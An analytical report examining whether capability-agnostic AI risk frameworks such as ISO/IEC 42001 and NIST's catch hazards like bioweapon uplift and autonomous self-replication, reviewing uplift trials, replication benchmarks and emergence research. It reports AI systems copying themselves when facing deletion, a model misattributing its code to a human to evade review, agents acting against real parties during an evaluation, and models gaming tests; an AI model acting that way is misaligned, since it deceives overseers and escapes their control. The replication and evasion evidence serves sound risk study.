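# Can risk frameworks that ignore AI capability handle risks that appear only at high capability?

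## The question and the terms it needs

An AI risk framework is a set of procedures an organisation uses to identify what harm its AI systems might do, decide how much risk it can accept and reduce the rest. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies publish them. Many apply one process to every AI system, from a spam filter to the largest language model, and rank a system's risk by what its owner uses it for. This approach suits a tool that sorts job applications or reads X-rays, but it is less clear that it suits a system built for no particular purpose.

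A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and has no single application. Its developer might declare only that it is for helping people with whatever they bring to it. The same model could also be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, though nobody intended it to. An accurate account of the model's purpose, setting and customers would leave out this ability.

The case is close to real. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The practical value of such help is unsettled. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with model access were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as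 those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no gain in how often novices completed the main sequence of tasks in a physical laboratory, though few people in either group finished.

If an organisation follows a risk framework that doesn't consider what the model can do, would it catch dangers that appear only at high capability before it is too late?

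### Hazard, risk and the yardstick

The ISO/IEC guide *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the probability of the harm combined with its severity. Bleach under the sink is a hazard in every house, but the risk depends on whether a toddler lives there and whether the cupboard locks. A model's ability to troubleshoot a virus culture is a hazard in the same sense, and the risk depends on who can use the model, what they want, which safeguards are in place and what they would need besides advice.

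ISO 31000, a general standard for managing any organisation's risks, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including gains. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) preferred the narrower definition for the most advanced AI because it keeps attention on harm to people.

Capability means what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. Use context means the purpose, setting and users for which someone deploys it. Use context can easily change while capability stays the same. For example, a model that a bank licenses to summarise loan files can still do everything it could do before, unless someone has removed or blocked an ability.

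Risk criteria are the standards an organisation sets in advance to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Older industries use numerical criteria. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI companies did not appear to have any such limit in 2024, but several had capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required.

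There are now three competing approaches to governing these risks. Generic standards set out one process for any AI system. They include some ISO standards and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST describes as "use-case agnostic". Frontier safety policies are developers' published plans for testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Compute-triggered laws impose duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

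A framework is capability-agnostic if its duties do not change with the model's capabilities. Generic standards are the obvious candidates. Compute laws are harder to classify because training compute is only a proxy for capability. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that anyone can measure early. Capability is a better proxy but harder to measure. Direct estimates of risk would be best, but in their view nobody can yet make them reliably enough to base decisions on.

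### The argument under test

The case against capability-agnostic frameworks runs as follows.

1. Some severe hazards come from what a model can do, whatever its intended use.
2. Capability-agnostic frameworks find risks by starting from intended use.
3. So they do not prompt anyone to look for these hazards before harm occurs.
4. They contain no trigger that tightens duties as capability rises, and no outside limit on acceptable risk.

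Therefore they miss such hazards, or act late, even when organisations follow them faithfully.

It is hard to deny that some hazards come from ability alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Autonomous replication, in which a model obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human help, would not require a user with a bad purpose.

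Defenders of use-based frameworks can answer that risk depends on more than capability. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are, that determine how likely it is. This is a good reason not to judge risk by capability alone, but it does not refute the premise, which is about hazards, because an organisation cannot estimate the risk from a hazard it never identified.

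So far, the evidence supports the premise that the frameworks start from intended use. Guide 51 recommends a fixed order of steps: identify the likely users, identify the intended use and assess the foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards that arise in the conditions of use, estimate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI framework, gives the most urgent attention to the highest risks "within a given context of use".

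But Guide 51's procedure also contains the best evidence against the argument, because it includes "foreseeable misuse". ISO/IEC define this as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A would-be poisoner asking a chatbot for help is now quite predictable, so a company that followed the procedure honestly would record that case before it started listing hazards.

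One reply is that the guide's example users are elderly people, children and people with disabilities, which suggests that its drafters had accidents in mind more than malice. They also tie some predictions to the "collective experience of the end user population", and users have no such experience of a capability that no earlier model had. However, Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and they class this as a failure of implementation, not of the established frameworks. If they are right, the weakest step in the argument is the one from "starts with intended use" to "prompts nobody to look".

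The last premise makes two claims that need separate checks: that no outside limit on risk exists, and that duties do not tighten as capability rises. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and where no established guideline exists, it leaves organisations to define a reasonable one. This is relevant only to the first claim. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the missing limit. The second claim needs its own check because a company could adopt a strict capability trigger and still choose for itself how much risk to run.

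The words "follow them faithfully" matter too. If a company skips its misuse assessment to make a launch date, the company is at fault rather than the framework. The argument depends on a case in which a company did everything the framework required and still missed the risk or found it too late.

### Three ways to fail

This could happen to such a company because its framework cannot represent the hazard. If every row of a risk register begins with a deployed application, the register has no row for a dangerous ability in a model that has no application yet, however diligently the company fills it in. Fixing this would require changing the framework's basic definitions.

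Or the framework may allow companies to look for the hazard without requiring them to. A hurried company that doesn't look then passes the same audit as a careful one that does. The framework needs to make looking a requirement, but its definitions can stay as they are.

The remaining possibility is that the duty exists but starts too late. If it begins at public release, it doesn't cover internal deployment, the period in which a developer runs a new model inside the company. During that period, thieves might copy the model, or it might act harmfully by itself. The fix would then be to start the duty earlier.

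Guide 51's phrase "potential source of harm" does not exclude a model's abilities. Based on that wording, at least, the objection that the framework does not mention capability looks more promising than the objection that it cannot account for it.

### What "only at high capability" can mean

A hazard might be absent below some level of capability. For example, a model that knows no virology cannot help with virology. The hazard might instead be present but negligible at first, and then grow fast. Or it might already be serious but unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

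Fast growth from almost nothing is easy to underrate. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*. Its chance of finishing is *p*<sup>10</sup>. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps as the length of the longest task that such a model finishes half the time.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Task length finished half the time |
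|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.001 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | about 0.35 | 6 to 7 steps |
| 0.99 | about 0.90 | about 69 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more to the chance of finishing than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. An evaluator who scored only finished tasks would see a model that fails, then one that sometimes works, then one that nearly always does, even though the underlying skill improved continuously. At 0.5 per step, an evaluator who ran a hundred attempts would record no successes about nine times in ten, and might well conclude that the model lacked the ability. The laboratory trial of novices is a mild real-world parallel. Exploratory analyses indicated that novices with model access got further through the protocols, even though they did not finish more often.

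The underlying progress does not have to speed up either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that because error per step typically falls as a power law in training computation, and computation has grown exponentially, the length of task that a model can complete grows exponentially over time.

The example simplifies by assuming that every step is equally and independently hard and that one mistake ends the attempt. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for real software tasks, with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish that the chance of failure is constant, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments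 on two open models and found that doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a task went on, partly because models that had made mistakes became more likely to make more. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering.

If steps get harder inside longer tasks, the real chance of finishing is lower than the table's figures and starts to rise later. Recovery from errors has a strong opposite effect. A model that gets a step right nine times in ten, notices every failure and has one independent second try succeeds 99 times in 100 at each step. Its chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 0.35 to 0.90 without any new training.

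### Whether abilities emerge abruptly

Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether sudden jumps in ability are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was three-digit arithmetic, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases on one large benchmark appeared under either of two all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became smooth.

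*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still reported jumps on two knowledge tests under continuous scoring, once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain point. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that continuous measures smooth some jumps and leave others. The newest evidence supports real jumps. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined saved stages of existing language models, from ten training runs at each of five sizes. The probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then rose sharply, at a different moment in each run. Models they trained on artificial puzzles also learned in sudden jumps. These were very small models doing simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, so the results are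 weak evidence about how models gain abilities in a field like virology.

The dispute matters less for risk management than it might seem, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. For example, a partly made pathogen infects nobody. The all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise is therefore close to what a safety regulator cares about. Their result does support measuring the individual steps of a task, which can reveal a smooth rise that testing only for the finished product would miss. If Baherwani and colleagues' finding extends to larger models and harder tasks, even step-by-step measurement will sometimes give no warning, and testing would have to continue throughout training.

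### Four questions for any framework

Four questions separate a framework that handles such hazards from one that does not.

1. Does it name the hazard?
2. What triggers the search for it?
3. Who sets acceptable risk?
4. What must happen once someone finds it?

A framework can do well at one part of handling a risk and badly at the next. In assessing Mythos 5.1 before release, Anthropic named chemical and biological weapons as risks. But the threshold came from Anthropic's own policy, so the developer also judged what risk was acceptable. Anthropic acted on the assessment by releasing a companion model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

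## Bioweapon uplift and autonomous replication

The argument's first premise is that some severe hazards come from what a model can do, regardless of how its owner intends it to be used. Bioweapon uplift and autonomous replication are good tests of this premise because researchers have been trying to measure both since 2023 and because the two work very differently. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had, while replication, at least in principle, doesn't require a person to carry out the task.

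### How an uplift study works

A review led by RAND, a US research institute, defines uplift studies as measuring AI's effect on human performance "relative to a status quo" (abstract published by Signature Science, 2026). A model that explains a laboratory procedure perfectly provides no uplift if a novice could have learned the procedure just as well from a video. Measuring uplift therefore requires a control group, and the usual design is a randomised controlled trial, as in medicine.

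Tests of a model alone cannot show how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that it was unclear what this result meant for a novice doing lab work.

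For that trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the Massachusetts research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone, on laptops that blocked AI tools. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models, so that the comparison would not depend on who already knew how to write good prompts.

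The participants then worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use. The models' filters for dangerous requests were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those safeguards. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from scored the results. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which stopped them from choosing a more favorable one later.

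### What the studies found

The first controlled studies found little effect. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, 36 people in small teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models sometimes refused to answer, so the exercise may have understated how much they could help.

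OpenAI published its own study the same month. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the biologists a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023.

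Later models did much better, at least on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a study in which 57 novices worked on eight groups of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices alternated between having models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The researchers found a fourfold gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

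Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, so this comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

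The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, found something similar for written laboratory instructions. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with models as for non-experts with only the internet.

Results from the physical laboratory are much harder to interpret. In Active Site's trial, four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three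 quarters or more than doubling them.

There were signs that models helped people with the steps before the final one. People with models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

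One popular explanation for why so few people finished is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that nobody can pick up from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this fully explains the result. In the original count for one task, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the obstacle. A reanalysis of participants' notebooks found that only 29 of the 56 had tried something that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

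Many of the other participants had gone wrong earlier, at a step that needs only a computer, and the models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, but they cannot tell whether the people who went wrong early would have failed later anyway. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result mostly describes mid-2025 models and may already be out of date, though it would take another trial to find out.

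The evidence also conflicts on whether using a model more makes success more likely. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such relationship on the one task with enough successes to analyse.

Developers also run trials. Anthropic's 2025 trials were small, but they showed enough uplift to contribute to its decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol with help from Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, so progress was not steady from one model to the next. Nobody produced a complete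 protocol. In a second trial, on planning a biological catastrophe, assessors judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Anthropic was more worried a few months later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

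The intended use barely changed over this period, since GPT-4 and Mythos 5 are both general-purpose assistants. The shift from a paper exercise in which the model made no detectable difference to a developer's warning about well-resourced attackers comes mostly from what the models can do, though some of it may come from better studies.

### From a laboratory score to an attack

An uplift score measures only part of what determines the probability of an attack. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up somewhere to work, join all the steps together and avoid being noticed. Active Site's trial left out the first two and ran the steps as separate tasks, some simplified. The participants also had no wish to hurt anyone, and it is hard to know whether people who do would be more persistent or less competent.

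One attempt to bridge the gap is to ask forecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This would make sense if novices like those in the trial accounted for a quarter of the present risk. If their successes rose fivefold and nothing else changed, the total risk would be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 times its present level, though the forecasters may have reasoned quite differently. The same forecasters and experts had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without, far above the actual rates, so their estimates deserve some caution.

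People also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Active Site's completion rates seem to be evidence against this, but the reanalysis suggests that some of those failures had little to do with laboratory skill.

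Novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone who already has training and equipment needs much less help to become dangerous, and in OpenAI's 2024 study the experts gained more than the students. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test many more biological designs than before and let a wider range of people run some design work. A trial that recruits only beginners would miss the effect on experts.

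Trials are also slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. Question-and-answer tests are quicker, but they become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model will therefore usually have only quick test results that are weak evidence about attacks, or trial results for an older model.

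### Testing whether a model can copy itself

Evaluators divide autonomous replication into several abilities. The model must obtain money, computing power and its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. It must then install and start a copy of itself on another machine, and keep the copy running when somebody tries to remove it. Evaluators can score each ability separately or test the whole sequence.

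In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested simple agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks relevant to autonomous replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, is a larger set of 20 evaluations covering the component abilities. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached over 60% by summer 2025.

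Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI says the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely at the time to succeed in real conditions.

RepliBench scores are easy to overinterpret because the evaluations test the parts of autonomous replication separately. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Some reported results also allow repeated attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it needed only one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

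Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence. They gave an agent one instruction, to break into another machine on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
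| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The jump from 16% to 81% took three months, which is consistent with fast growth from compounding steps. If the eight milestones recorded in each run were equally hard, a rise from about 80% to 97% at each would be enough to produce it. They were not equally hard. All the models were good at breaking in, but they differed on the later steps. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 for a finished copy would have seen no successes in 132 runs, and then 12 in 36 runs of the next model.

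The test machines were very easy targets, each with a single simple weakness and no other defences. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a different, publicly available model because they have no access to their own. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, which lowered its success rate over all runs to about 15%.

Smaller models with public weights copied themselves in up to a third of runs. In one demonstration, such a model spread through a chain of three more machines in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

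In the newest work, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for Anthropic whether models could spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests.

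A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), reports that the simplified tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They thought copies might take days to double, but would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off.

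All of this evidence is about ability, so we can infer little from it about whether a model would try. By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. Other researchers have tested how models behave under pressure. In one test in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), the agent's deployment is marked for deletion and gradually shrinks. The agent succeeds if it sets up a separate deployment with at least three copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a similar scenario, in which an automated process keeps scaling down running services.

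Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressures. But the goal in these scenarios is to keep the service running, so an agent that copies itself may simply be doing its assigned task. And when a model runs on the developer's servers, the "copy" includes only the software around the model, so the developer could disable every such copy by cutting off access.

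There is strong evidence that AI systems' ability to replicate autonomously has risen quickly, but only weak evidence about whether they would do so unprompted. This is enough to treat autonomous replication as a hazard, but not to quantify the risk.

### Hazards that come before use

Bioweapon uplift and autonomous replication create different problems for a framework that starts from intended use. Uplift requires a malicious user. No statement of intended use mentions such a user, but a company can record one under foreseeable misuse. Assessing the risk from that user still requires knowing enough about the model. In 2023, an honest analyst could have recorded the attacker and concluded from the studies then available that the model made little difference.

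Autonomous replication fits less well under foreseeable misuse, which ISO/IEC defines in terms of predictable human behaviour. If a person deliberately released a self-copying agent, that would be ordinary misuse, but a model that copies itself on its own initiative fits more naturally under malfunctions. An organisation might list "the agent copies itself to avoid being shut down" as a malfunction of an agent that manages servers. It is much less likely to think of this for an assistant that summarises loan files, even if the same model runs both.

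Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, starts using it internally in February and decides in April what product to build with it. Until April there is no customer and no declared purpose to assess. But the model has its abilities from January, and from February it may have tools, network access and plenty of work to do.

Heavy internal use of this kind is now normal. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The company's system card for Mythos 5 lists the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, including a case in which Claude tried to claim that its code came from a human to avoid a second review. This was an attempt to get around a control, though it was far short of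 replication.

Testing can also cause harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine evaluation. They had given agents a cybersecurity puzzle, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

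No product or customer was involved. The agents' purpose was to solve the puzzle, which would have sounded harmless if described. AISI knows far more about model capabilities than most organisations do, so measuring capability does not guarantee safety either.

Defenders of use-based frameworks can fairly reply that a company can treat internal use like any other use context, in which the users are its engineers, the purpose is writing code and the setting is its own servers. A framework that covers internal use in this way can represent the hazard. It is unclear whether anything would prompt the company to include internal use before the model starts work. An entry that reads "coding assistant for staff" does not obviously lead anyone to ask whether the assistant could run copies of itself elsewhere.

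Weight theft also comes before use. A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's capabilities without the limits in the developer's terms of service. AISI says safeguards become weak once someone has a model's weights, because cheap techniques can remove its trained refusals, the holder can switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses afterwards. AISI was writing about openly published models, but the same would apply to a stolen one.

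The developer's planned use for a model has almost no bearing on how bad its theft would be. A model intended only for internal research could be the most valuable one to steal. By the end of training, and preferably earlier, the developer has to know what the model could do in someone else's hands in order to decide how carefully to guard it.

### How much depends on context

One objection is that both hazards still depend on context. Someone using a model to make a bioweapon still needs a laboratory, materials and time, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. A self-copying model needs computers it can get into, and their owners can fix security weaknesses and watch for intruders. On this view, the danger comes from poor defences, so it is a mistake to call it a property of the model.

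Much of this is right. Every successful replication test described above used simplified conditions, and AISI thought real-world success unlikely in 2025. Outside defences can also help a lot against weaker attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which governments have to deter instead. Ability alone is therefore not enough to cause harm.

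But "context" has a different meaning in this objection than in the frameworks, where it covers a model's intended use and not DNA screening or the security of a stranger's television box. A bank that licenses a model for loan files, for example, would not include in its description of that use whether DNA suppliers check their orders. So a framework can examine intended use without examining outside defences, even if those defences determine how large the risk is.

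The effectiveness of the defences also changes as models improve. According to the notes in *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that served their purpose or ones that evaded screening, but could not reliably do both. That is reassuring for now, but it depends on the model's ability, and the next model may be able to do both.

Another defence is to withhold details of specialised biological AI tools. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding the details would protect much less. The need for people with laboratory skills may also shrink. OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.2 included an outside evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself, though only in simulation and with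 harmless organisms (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

A weaker version of the premise holds. A model can pose these hazards only if it is capable enough, and its intended use is a poor guide to its capability, but outside conditions also strongly affect how likely and how severe the harm is.

The people who run the outside defences, such as DNA suppliers and network owners, also need to know which capabilities to expect. AISI's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when defenders learn of a capability, or expect it, and when malicious actors can use it. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but only if someone has tested the model and told them. The buffer may be short, since AISI estimated in late 2025 that the best openly available models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones.

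## ISO management-system standards

DNA suppliers and network owners can prepare for a dangerous capability only if somebody has tested for it, and a generic standard may not lead a company to run that test. The most general standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

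ISO 31000, published in the UK as BSI's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), offers guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adds advice about AI. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, it follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds sub-clauses where they are needed for AI.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its product performs. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Unlike ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which advise on what an organisation "should" do, ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what it "shall" do, so an auditor can find that a company has failed to comply.

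### The process

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 share the same basic steps.

| Step | What the organisation does | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Decides what the process covers and describes the surroundings | 6.3.2, 6.3.3 | 4.1, 4.3 |
| Criteria | Decides how much risk is acceptable | 6.3.4 | 6.1.1 |
| Identification | Finds and describes risks | 6.4.2 | 6.1.2 c |
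| Analysis | Estimates consequences and likelihood | 6.4.3 | 6.1.2 d |
| Evaluation | Compares the estimates with the criteria | 6.4.4 | 6.1.2 e |
| Treatment | Chooses and applies measures | 6.5 | 6.1.3, 8.3 |
| Review | Checks the results and repeats the assessment | 6.6 | 8.2, 9.1 to 9.3 |

ISO/IEC 42001 adds an "AI system impact assessment" (6.1.4), in which the organisation assesses how its AI could affect individuals and societies. The organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment.

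### Risk to objectives and harm to people

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. Guide 51 defines risk in terms of harm, regardless of who suffers it. Which definition a company uses can change what it decides to do.

Suppose a model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost society $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be worth buying if the company counted harm to society, but not if it counted only its own losses.

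These numbers are invented, but organisations do reason this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) describes a technique from another standard, IEC 31010, called risk bearing capacity. It measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals.

A company can make public safety one of its objectives. ISO 31000 advises organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders when they set criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. One of its notes lets a company adopt Guide 51's definition of risk but does not require it to.

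The two approaches also differ on what to do about a risk. Under ISO 31000, the options include buying insurance, retaining the risk "by informed decision" and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Guide 51 sets an order of priority. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as safer design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For a language model, this might mean first removing dangerous material from the training data, then filtering requests, then warning users in the terms of service. Insurance, which ISO 31000 allows, would compensate the company after an attack but wouldn't make anyone safer.

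### Taking the bioweapon hazard through the steps

Suppose a company wants to comply with ISO/IEC 42001. It has just trained a general-purpose assistant that could help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody at the company knows this yet.

The company sets the scope of its own management system. It must consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and write the scope down, but it could include only a customer-support product and leave out its research models. It could also include everything, because the standard covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The standard can therefore apply to a model before release, while only the company's own engineers use it.

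The company must set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but the standard doesn't supply a limit. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set limits. The US aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, converts to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. If 10,000 aircraft were always in the air, that would be about one every eleven years. *Open Problems* also reports that the UK nuclear industry has an upper limit of one in 10,000 per plant per year and treats a risk of death below one in a million as "broadly acceptable".

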